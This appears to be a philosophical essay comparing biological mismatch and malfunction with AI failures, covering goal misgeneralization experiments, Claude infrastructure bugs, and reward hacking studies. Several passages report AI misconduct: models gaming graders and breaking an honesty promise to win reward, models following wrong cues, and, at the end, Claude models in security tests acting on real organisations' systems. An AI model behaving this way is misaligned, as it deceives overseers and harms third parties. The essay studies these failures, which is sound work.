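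An AI model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot suffer lasting damage of this kind merely from unfamiliar situations. If its owners return it to the old conditions, it will behave as it did before. But a model that keeps learning during use may change for the worse, and a robot can be physically damaged. The robot that drives slightly too far to the left and scrapes the shelves might eventually knock a camera out of position. Widening the aisles would then not be enough, because the camera would also need repair.

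Fagerberg applies the same distinction inside the body, where each part is an environment for the others. The vagus nerve helps regulate the heart, which is supposed to adjust its rate to the nerve's signals. If the nerve is overactive, the heart may beat too slowly to supply the body with enough oxygen. The nerve is malfunctioning, but the heart is responding as it should to a bad signal, a condition Fagerberg calls a somatic mismatch. Two doctors can therefore give the same patient different but correct diagnoses, depending on whether they are asked about the nerve or the heart. The parts of a complex AI system also depend on each other, so it may be impossible to say whether the system's failure is a mismatch or a malfunction without specifying the part.

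### Four ways of going wrong

*Biological Criteria of Disease* (Matthewson and Griffiths, 2017) starts from the observation that biologists recognise more ways for an organism to do badly than philosophers of medicine usually consider. It describes four of them, and Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, sets them out with their examples:

- Mechanism failure. One strain of mice has faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, and the mice become obese.
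- An abnormal environment. Male glow-worms fail to find mates in brightly lit human settlements, because their way of finding mates evolved without artificial light.
- An inhospitable environment. A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces fewer seeds than one on good ground. The flower is doing what it evolved to do there, and poor ground is nothing new for the species.
- A failed heuristic. An organism develops according to a rule that is usually a good bet, and loses the bet, like the water flea with useless armour. People born in cold climates develop fewer sweat glands, which is a disadvantage if they later move somewhere hot.

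The four ways of going wrong are judged by two standards. The first is historical. A mechanism failure departs from what natural selection designed a trait to do, and an abnormal environment departs from the setting it designed the trait for, so biologists look to the past to identify them. The second standard is fitness, which inhospitable environments and failed heuristics reduce whatever the organism's history. Matthewson and Griffiths think a condition is pathological only if the organism fails by at least one of these standards.

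The table asks two questions about each way of going wrong and adds an invented counterpart for the warehouse robot.

| | Does the part do its own job? | Is the environment of a kind that shaped the trait? | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism failure | No | Usually | A camera breaks |
| Abnormal environment | Yes in a signal failure, no in a fuel failure | No | Yellow lines lead into work areas, or the building is dark |
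| Inhospitable environment | Yes | Yes | The dock is often closed, as it was at times in training |
| Failed heuristic | Yes | Yes | A normally reliable line happens to end in a work area |

The abnormal environment has two answers in the first column because Matthewson and Griffiths do not separate fuel failures from signal failures. Their human example is carbon monoxide poisoning, in which every mechanism in the body could be working as selected. That is doubtful if we describe functions as narrowly as Fagerberg does, because carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen in red blood cells, so the cells can no longer perform their own function of carrying oxygen. The glow-worms could be either kind of failure. If the males fly to street lamps, they are responding to a misleading signal, but if the lamps only make the females' glow too hard to see, the males lack something their search requires.

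The philosopher Peter Schwartz objects that something can go wrong for an organism without anything being wrong with it. A monkey flower on poor soil is unlucky but not diseased. By this reasoning, an organism could be diseased only if one of its mechanisms failed. Schwartz also suspects that when no mechanism has failed, talk of things "going wrong" is a figure of speech, or a perspective that biologists adopt, rather than an objective claim.

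Veit defends Matthewson and Griffiths. He argues that scientists often use vague or metaphorical language successfully, and that biology has few sharp boundaries. He also finds Schwartz inconsistent, since Schwartz had earlier argued that different areas of medicine may reasonably use different accounts of disease. Veit suggests that some philosophers should work out what can go wrong biologically, while others study how social values determine which of these failures count as diseases.

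Veit reasonably defends the four ways as science, but his reply does not remove the difference between something going wrong for an organism and something being wrong with it. Matthewson and Griffiths accept that something may go wrong for an organism without making it diseased, for instance when it is born into a slightly colder climate than the one it evolved for. Even if Schwartz is wrong about disease, a gosling that follows a fox still differs from a mouse with faulty receptors. Schwartz's wording can also describe AI failures, where the term "disease" does not help. Something is wrong with a robot whose camera has broken, whereas things go wrong for a robot with working cameras in a building where the yellow lines mislead it. In the second case, someone has to choose the standard for what counts as going wrong.

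Harmful traits that are not malfunctioning are of several kinds. Some lack an input they need, some respond to misleading signals, some do as well as possible in hard conditions, and some follow rules that work well on average but failed this time. Others, such as the robot's drift to the left, never had a function. These traits have little in common beyond the absence of malfunction, which gives little guidance on how to help. Lungs without air need air, while the gosling needs protection from foxes or a human who makes sure that it sees its mother first. Better soil would help the monkey flower, but it would help almost any plant. A rule that occasionally fails may need no correction unless a more reliable cue is available.

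Only some of these cases count as "mismatch", and writers disagree about which. Griffiths and Bourrat include failed bets, whereas Fagerberg requires that the actual environment differ from the one in which the trait evolved. A signal failure in a changed environment is the clearest case of a trait that neither succeeds nor malfunctions, because the part does its own job and the harm comes from a change in what the signal means. Fuel failures are closer to malfunctions because the part has stopped doing its job.

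### Can software malfunction?

The philosopher David Papineau describes a word processor with a bug that deletes a passage whenever someone tries to double-space it. This happens on every make of computer, even though the chips are working. Fagerberg uses the example to explain how software can fail when hardware does not. Engineers designed the hardware to carry out whatever instructions it receives and may never have thought about double-spacing, but the word processor's programmers did. Double-spacing is therefore a function of the software and not of the hardware, and Fagerberg counts the bug as a software dysfunction because the program does not do what its designers intended.

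Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software cannot fail in this way. They begin with two kinds of malfunction in ordinary artefacts. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact misfunctions when it can do its job but also has an unwanted side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

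A side effect must also be avoidable to count as a misfunction. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens cook without doing so. Floridi and colleagues do not call a petrol car's pollution a misfunction as long as people have no comparable car that avoids it. They expect that opinion may change as cleaner vehicles become common. The same car, unchanged, would then misfunction because people would have a better alternative.

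One finds a dysfunction by comparing an artefact with others of its type, but this comparison fails for software. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y, but by mistake writes one that adds them. Every copy will compute x + y, exactly as the code specifies, so no copy is less reliable than any other. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies are not malfunctioning. The mistake is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it. If one copy behaves differently from the rest, the hardware is at fault.

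Other programs may also come between the code and the result. A compiler, for example, translates code into machine instructions, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program produce the wrong result. Floridi and colleagues then attribute the error to the compiler, which is itself software, so its bug is also a design error.

Floridi and colleagues treat unwanted side effects in much the same way. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the name of a file that the operating system needed at startup, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare them with. They allow only that one type of software can misfunction by comparison with another. For example, a word processor that restarts whenever the user performs a certain operation misfunctions, in a loose sense, if a rival product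 can perform the same operation without restarting.

The argument against dysfunction works only if the code is the standard for judging the program. Biologists say that the obese mice's leptin receptors have failed, because they compare them with the receptors that natural selection favoured. If they used a standard like the code, they would have to call the receptors normal, since the mice develop as their genes specify and their receptors are no worse than those of other mice of their strain. Floridi and colleagues say that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, the model would be badly designed, but they accept that someone might call it dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. In the same sense, the program that adds could be dysfunctional compared with programs for multiplying. Floridi and colleagues therefore agree with Fagerberg about what the program does, and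 disagree largely about whether to judge it by its code or by its designer's intention.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument at a different point. They find two assumptions behind it, which they call "complete control" and "self-containedness". If software is a self-contained unit through which engineers fully control what a machine does, then any failure must come either from the hardware or from the engineers. De Haas and Houkes reject both assumptions. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find all its faults reliably, and many people and processes play a part in creating and running it. As a result, a program's performance can get worse without either a hardware failure or a design error.

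The point about complexity is the weaker of the two. It shows that engineers are not always to blame for a fault, but a fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design. The point about self-containedness is a stronger objection to the argument, because it means that the code alone does not determine what the machine will do. For example, a booking program might read dates from another company's service, with the day before the month. If that company starts putting the month first, the program will reserve rooms for the wrong days, although its code has not changed and all the hardware works.

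De Haas and Houkes conclude that the case against software malfunctions fails, but the booking program looks more like an example of signal failure. It still reads the first number as the day, as it was designed to, but that number now means something else. It may be fair to call this a design error if such changes are common enough that the programmers should have foreseen this one. But if every failure to anticipate a change is a design error, then the mayfly's visual system is also badly designed, because it doesn't account for solar panels.

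### The design of a trained network

Floridi and colleagues describe people producing software by specifying a task, choosing a method and writing it down as code. A trained neural network does not fit this description well. Engineers write the code that trains the network and the code that runs it, but they do not write the policy. Nobody wrote the warehouse robot's rule of following yellow lines, which is somewhere in the numbers that training adjusted.

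If we treated these numbers as the network's design, the design could never help anyone identify a failure. The numbers determine what the network does, as code determines what an ordinary program does, so the network would satisfy its design whatever it did. A robot that drives into a crowd would match its design as well as one that stops. The engineers' training code does not provide a standard for the robot's behaviour either, because it may contain no mistakes and still produce a robot that follows lines into work areas.

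Fagerberg compares brains with computers. Ordinary software gets its functions while people are writing it, before any machine runs it, but the brain has no such stage. Its parts have their functions because selection favoured their effects. In her view the same is true of learned abilities, such as reading English, because learning changes connections in the brain on the basis of their effects. She concludes that mental disorders cannot be like software bugs, because there is no designer who could have written a faulty mind for a healthy brain to run.

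A trained network resembles both organisms and ordinary software. Like a word processor, it is a set of instructions and numbers that can run on many machines and be copied exactly. But its policy developed more like a learned ability, since training kept the rule about yellow lines because the rule earned points. If training can give a behaviour a function, then the history of what training rewarded sets that function, as a design does for ordinary software, and no document or piece of code does. The robot's proximal function would be to follow yellow lines, and bringing crates to the dock would be a more distant selected effect. Developers may also have intended something that the reward did not capture, and whether the intention or the reward sets the function is a separate question.

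Fagerberg's reservations about using learned functions to define disorders are also relevant to AI. A woman who unlearns a lifetime of bad habits has stopped doing something that learning selected, but she isn't ill. Similarly, developers who train a harmful habit out of a model haven't damaged it, even though the model no longer does what its earlier training rewarded. Fagerberg also discusses "Little Albert", a child whom two psychologists conditioned to fear rats and other furry things in an experiment published in 1920. Albert's fear was plausibly a disorder, even though it may have come from normal learning. A model can likewise learn a harmful behaviour through training that worked normally, and we can call that behaviour bad without calling it a malfunction.

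Malfunctions are still possible on this view. Training produces a set of numbers, and every deployed copy of the model should compute with those numbers correctly. If a storage fault changes some of them, or a faulty program or chip miscalculates, the copy no longer does what the trained model does. Engineers can look for such a fault by giving the same input to the suspect copy and to one they trust, though they may need to compare many answers because many models choose their words partly at random. Floridi and colleagues would still deny that the software copy itself has malfunctioned, and would blame the hardware or the design of another program. But people who use an AI system use all these parts together, and one of them has failed to do its job.

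### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

A clear example of an AI malfunction occurred in August and early September 2025, when users of Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, began to complain of worse answers. The decline looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes it to three separate bugs in the infrastructure, the machines and programs that run the models for users.

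One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% at its worst. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, encountered the problem at least once. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had far more trouble than the overall percentages suggest.

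According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one of the other two bugs put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the second made the system select lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic traced the faulty selection to a bug in a compiler, the kind of program that Floridi and colleagues discuss.

These were malfunctions because parts of the system failed to do their jobs in the conditions they were built for. The router sent some requests to the wrong servers. Users had not started asking new kinds of questions, and the explanation does not require any change in what the models had learned in training. Anthropic could therefore solve the problem by correcting the infrastructure, without retraining the models.

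Floridi and colleagues could reasonably describe all three bugs as design errors, since people had written or configured the programs responsible. The case also supports de Haas and Houkes, because the quality of an answer depended on the route a request took and the programs that processed it, as well as on the model. Nobody could have predicted the odd characters from the model's weights alone. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ reports that commentators noticed the difficulty this creates.

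If we consider only the trained model, the misdirected requests somewhat resemble Fagerberg's example of the heart and the vagus nerve. The model was intact, but another part of the system malfunctioned and sent it the wrong requests. That does not make the whole failure a mismatch, just as a heart that responds correctly does not make a patient with an overactive vagus nerve healthy.

Engineers could compare the warehouse robot with a trusted copy by installing its policy on a new machine with perfect cameras. Sent down the same yellow line, the new machine would drive into the same work area. By contrast, a user whose request went to the wrong server could have received a normal answer from the right one.

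Comparing different routes to the same model can also show where a fault is. In April 2026, Anthropic resolved another series of complaints about worse responses. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code and two other products built around the models. The API, which other companies' programs use to access the models directly, had kept working normally, so the cause had to be in the products, not in the models or the servers running them.

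## Goal misgeneralization as a candidate for mismatch

The bugs in Claude's infrastructure were malfunctions, but a model can also fail after a deployment shift while running exactly as it did in training. AI researchers distinguish two kinds of such failure. In capability misgeneralization, the model stops acting competently towards any goal and may, for instance, get stuck or move at random. In goal misgeneralization, the model stays competent but works towards a goal its designers did not intend, although its behaviour in training looked right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, all with game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other kinds of learning.

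The distinction matters because competent failures can do more damage. A lost robot may bump into a shelf, but one that navigates skilfully towards the wrong place will reach it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that fixing one kind of failure can worsen the other. If a model plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions will make it less clumsy, but they will also make it more effective at bringing about the wrong outcome if it evaluates those results by the wrong standard.

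Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path a model takes in the new environment. An "agent" pursues some reward, which need not be the one its designers used in training. A "device" follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. The model misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

p_agent(path) > p_device(path),

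which means that the path is more probable if the model is pursuing something. They tried this out on a small grid. One policy kept going to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation classed it as an agent with near certainty. Another got stuck when its starting square changed, and the calculation gave only a 7% probability that it was an agent.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be able to do what its designers wanted, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Otherwise they would call the failure a loss of capability. Neither definition requires the model to have anything like a desire.

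### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right end, and it generally ignored the coin on the way.

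When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents missed it much less often in the new levels, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. They also made the coin invisible to the original agent, and its score hardly changed, so it had apparently been collecting coins by running into them. The agents in the first experiment missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

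CoinRun fits the outline of mismatch well. The trait is the agent's tendency to move right past whatever is in its way. The reference environment is the set of training levels with the coin at the end, the new environment is the set of levels with the coin elsewhere, and the harm is the loss of points. Agents trained on more varied levels can serve as the alternative that the repaired condition requires. Running right was as good a policy as looking for the coin in the old levels, because both led to it, but it is worse in the new ones. Greater difficulty doesn't explain this, since agents with more varied training do well in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants yet produced people who care more about things like food and love. The usual examples of this gap are contraception and ice cream.

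Their next test complicates the description of the trait. The training method has two components, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how many points to expect, and the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there, and its highest when the agent was touching the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it went through all 114 times it got that far. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned much about coins. Anyone who diagnoses a mismatch here has to say which component they mean.

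### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that another team built to study how agents learn from one another. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape full of obstacles, in an order that changes every time. It gains points for each correct sphere and loses them for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot sometimes led the way through the spheres in the correct order, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot was gone.

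The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed the mistake, because its observations included its recent rewards. The designers would have wanted it to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty, and then look for the right order itself.

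For comparison, they also turned the agent's view of the landscape upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. This failure was less harmful, since an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

### From games to language models

Language models can fail in the same way without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples in its prompt. In each, a computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression containing them. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to reply with a question such as "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question before answering.

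*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a closer counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned math word problems into four-option questions and trained language models on a version in which the correct answer was always A. A model could therefore earn full marks by solving the problems or by choosing A without reading them. When the researchers shuffled the options, many models kept choosing A. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, close to chance. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. But some larger models still solved most of the problems after the biased training, so a perfect coincidence in training can cause this failure but doesn't always do so.

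The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could check whether they had lost the ability to do the mathematics. In the most extreme case, an automated judge found that about 66% of a model's responses reasoned their way to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option. A cruder check, which only looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at about 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but by either measure the model could often still do what its designers wanted, as the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. The preference for A also spread to subjects that were not part of the training. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A rose from 27% to 77%. Further training on shuffled options removed the preference in some models, but in two of this model's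 training runs it still chose A on about 84% of these other questions.

A model can learn a wrong rule even when the intended behaviour would earn more reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small language model arithmetic questions with a hint about each answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint. If hints are right half the time, following them earns only half the reward available to a model that can do the arithmetic.

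*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the intended goal and some substitute call for different behaviour in a share α of the training situations. A policy that pursues the substitute might score nothing in those situations, but this lowers its average score by at most α. Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately the best, say within ε of the highest possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at a policy that pursues the substitute. The theorem does not show that this will happen, so it is consistent with the large effect that 2% of such situations had in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that keep seeking out the situations in which the current policy falls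 furthest short of the best one. These methods reduced goal misgeneralization in simulated mazes but did not always prevent it.

### Does Fagerberg's division carry over?

These two kinds of failure might correspond to Fagerberg's two kinds of mismatch. Goal misgeneralization would be signal failure, in which a trait responds as designed to a misleading cue, and capability misgeneralization would be fuel failure, in which the environment lacks something the trait needs.

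The spheres experiment fits the first half of the parallel very well. The agent follows an anti-expert much as Fagerberg's gosling follows a fox. In both cases the mechanism for following works, but following no longer leads to a good outcome. The small language model's hints and the warehouse robot's yellow lines are also misleading cues.

CoinRun fits less well, because it has no clear misleading cue. The wall cannot be the cue, since the agent ran straight through it. The start of a level, which in training meant that a coin lay to the right, is also a poor candidate, because if merely being in an environment counts as receiving a signal, almost every trait responds to one. Cofnas's peppered moths are a better comparison than the mayfly. Their pale colouring is not a response to anything, and it stopped hiding them when the bark turned dark. Moving right and choosing option A are fixed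 habits of the same sort. They are not fuel failures either, because the agent and the language model do everything they did before. Fagerberg's division therefore covers some goal misgeneralization, as signal failure, but not all of it.

The second half of the parallel fits the warehouse robot in the dark building, which lacks light and stops acting competently. The agent with the upside-down view is harder to place because its view still contains every sphere and obstacle, and flipping the image would restore the original view.

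Whether this agent is in fuel failure depends on how we describe the job of its steering mechanism. If the job is to move the agent towards the things it sees, the mechanism cannot work without an upright picture, so an upright picture is fuel. If the job is to turn each picture into a particular movement, the mechanism still does this perfectly, and the inverted picture is a misleading signal. Fagerberg and Garson prefer the most specific effect, which favours the second, narrower description. On their view, then, this standard example of capability misgeneralization is a signal failure.

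The parallel fails because Fagerberg asks whether a part does its own job, while AI researchers ask whether the behaviour as a whole still looks like the skilled pursuit of something. A misleading signal can make an agent competently do the wrong thing or make it flounder, depending on whether its responses still fit together. They do when an agent follows the wrong guide.

Incompetence can also have a cause other than mismatch. If a robot's camera came loose and hung upside down, the model would receive the same inverted pictures and might get stuck in the same way. The cause would be a malfunctioning camera mount, but nobody could tell that from the robot's movements alone.

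### Was moving right for the coin or for the end of the level?

To call CoinRun a mismatch in the sense that involves functions, we have to assume that moving right once achieved something it no longer achieves. A critic could argue that training never settled what this was:

1. The function of a behaviour is the effect that explains why training kept it.
2. In every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end happened together and earned the same 10 points.
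3. Training responds only to what happens in training, so it could not favour one of these effects over the other.
4. There is therefore no fact about which effect is the function.
5. If the function is to reach the coin, the agent fails in the new levels. If the function is to reach the right-hand end, it succeeds perfectly.

There would then be no fact about whether the agent has failed to perform its function, and so no fact about whether it is mismatched in this sense.

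The third premise has formal support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an environment ambiguous when training in it fits two goals that differ elsewhere, and proves that such training may produce an agent with the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues give a small numerical example. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of Alice, a customer who dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. It looks for a scoring rule that ranks the flight she chose above the others. The table shows one of her choices. The intended rule subtracts 1 for each unit of price, 5 for a stop and 3 for a night flight. The unintended rule also subtracts 5 for a stop, but it adds 1 for each unit of price and 2 for a night flight.

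| Flight | Intended rule | Unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, no stops, at night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

Both rules give the highest score to the flight that Alice chose. But if the choice is between two direct flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one at night, the unintended rule selects the one she would like less.

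Philosophers have long had a dispute of the same form about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, which in its natural surroundings are mostly flies, but it will also snap at an airgun pellet. The dispute is over whether the frog's visual system detects flies, food, or small dark moving things. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the system detects flies, but not if it detects small dark moving things. This poses a problem for philosophers who hold that what a mental state represents depends on evolved functions, because a theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Jerry Fodor, who raised it in 1990, and holds that nobody has yet answered it satisfactorily despite many attempts.

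One answer is that two effects can always occur together without being equally good candidates for the function, as with the pumping and thumping of a heart. The same is true in CoinRun, where the code awards points only for touching the coin. An agent that reached the end of a level without a coin would have earned nothing. No training level showed this, but it is still a fact about why the agent earned its points. The fourth premise therefore does not follow from the second and third.

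The work on hints shows why one has to look at causes here. Soubki and colleagues derive a formula for how much a visible trait, such as agreeing with the user, increases or decreases in one step of training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here T is the average amount of the trait in the model's responses, s is the amount in a particular response, and ω is the factor by which the training step changes that response's probability. The trait becomes more common if training tends to make the responses that show it more probable. This is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance can be the same for a trait that caused the reward and for one that merely accompanied it, so covariance alone cannot identify a function. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads this way although the reward does not explicitly target it. Their term covers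 following hints, but that trait is more like the mayfly's attraction to polarized light than the thumping of a heart, because following a hint was what made the answer correct when the hint was right.

The agent had to reach the end of the level to touch the coin, so reaching the end is not quite like thumping either. Both effects belong to one chain, in which the agent moves right, reaches the end, touches the coin and earns points. Fagerberg and Garson would say that only the first link, moving right, is the proximal function. The agent still moves right in the new levels, but the later effects for which training kept the habit no longer follow. The frog's eye would likewise have the function of detecting small dark moving things, and a pellet would be a misleading signal. On this account the fifth premise presents a false choice, because the agent succeeds at one link of the chain and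 fails at another, as one would expect of a mismatch.

Another response is to accept that some functions are indeterminate. Bergman (2024) defends this for theories of representation and examines how much indeterminacy they can tolerate. Accepting it would do little to weaken the diagnosis of CoinRun. Nothing in the agent is broken on any reading of the habit's function. Under the definition that Lloyd and colleagues use, mismatch requires only that a trait have a harmful effect it did not have before, and losing the coin is such an effect whatever the habit was for. Calling the loss harmful does require a standard, which the game's reward provides.

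The causal test gives a less welcome result when the reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that does what its developers want is indistinguishable from one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. But the grader's approval earned the reward whether or not the answer was good, just as touching the coin earned points wherever it lay. If we apply the test consistently, winning approval is a selected effect of the model's behaviour, which is not what the developers wanted.

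Højmark and colleagues separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so on this task the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that breaks its promise to get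 the grader's reward is not clearly mismatched, since it may be doing what training selected it to do.

### What behaviour can show about goals

It is also unclear whether these models have goals at all. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reports the objection that researchers can observe only what a system does, so they cannot know which goal it has learned, if any. Further tests can rule out particular goals, as the permeable wall ruled out the goal of reaching the wall, but other descriptions will always fit the results. The review also gives the possible reply that if a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is happening inside it.

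The objection is even weaker against a diagnosis of mismatch, which requires only a trait that is present in both environments. Biologists can call the fearlessness of island birds mismatched even though it is not a goal. Anyone making the diagnosis still has to describe the trait correctly, and with a model it helps to know how far its behaviour outside training forms a stable pattern.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) looked for such patterns in 108 agents. Each learned to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and most then learned to find a second one. The researchers then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and colours that no agent had trained on. They summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted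 the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required this consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest task is a poor guide to what it will pursue.

The feature an agent learns to follow seems to depend on details of the set-up. Brown and Young's agents usually relied on shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it favoured colour over shape, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

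In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid. From the model's internal activity, they could reconstruct a rough map of its position and destination. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Yet when the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, a detour nobody would have expected from the map alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of whether a system pursues goals, because both kinds of test measure how well some formal model fits the system. This is a reason to use the word "goal" cautiously, but internal evidence can still correct a mistaken description of a trait.

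Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner, which suggests that they had learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, and its choice depended on the layout, especially on how close the cheese was.

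Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 groups of values at one stage of the network's computation tracked the position of the cheese. In 40% of mazes, replacing these values with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes diverged. The figure was 11% when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen spot by raising one value out of 32,768, although the agent sometimes ignored the change, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

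So this agent was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and the layout determined which attraction prevailed. Going to the cheese and going to the corner each helped the agent earn its reward in training, so each has a selected effect. The balance between them hardly affected its score, because the cheese and the corner were always close together in training. In this, the balance resembles the warehouse robot's drift to the left of the line. If the balance is the harmful trait, the agent is mismatched by Lloyd and colleagues' definition, but Cofnas's definition does not apply, because the balance never had a function to lose.

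## AI failures that are harder to classify

In experiments such as CoinRun, researchers chose the reward, trained the agent and then changed one thing. When a large language model misbehaves, people outside the company that trained it often don't know exactly what its training rewarded, and several things may have changed at once. It still helps to ask whether the behaviour succeeded in training, what changed afterwards, and whether that change explains the harm. In some well-documented cases nothing needed to change, because training had rewarded the wrong thing.

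### Mismatch or a badly chosen reward

A policy's average score is V = Σ P(x) · R(x), and a deployment shift changes the probabilities P but not the reward R. Let U(x) be the score the developers would give the policy's behaviour in situation x if they could see all its effects. The reward is badly chosen if R differs from U.

Suppose the warehouse robot's trainers forget the penalty for driving into work areas, and the robot learns to take a shortcut through one because it is the quickest way to the dock in the training warehouse. Each trip earns 1 point under R but 1 − 5 = −4 under U. The robot is as dangerous in the training warehouse as anywhere else, so we don't need a move to a new building to explain the harm. The original robot, which follows yellow lines, earns full marks under both R and U until its owners move it.

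A behaviour is a candidate for mismatch if it was acceptable by U in the training situations and became harmful in new ones. If it was already bad by U in training and the reward did not reflect this, the reward was badly chosen.

A reward for reaching the end of a yellow line seems to fall between the two. It gives the same points as U on every trip in the training warehouse, where every line leads to the dock, but not in the second warehouse. Training with U would therefore have produced the same policy. A better reward could not have helped without different training situations, so it seems right to count this case as a mismatch.

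### Claude in tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic tests its models' computer security skills with exercises in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. In four incidents, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the model acted on real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first report, in July 2026, identified three of these incidents among 141,006 test runs, and a later search found the fourth.

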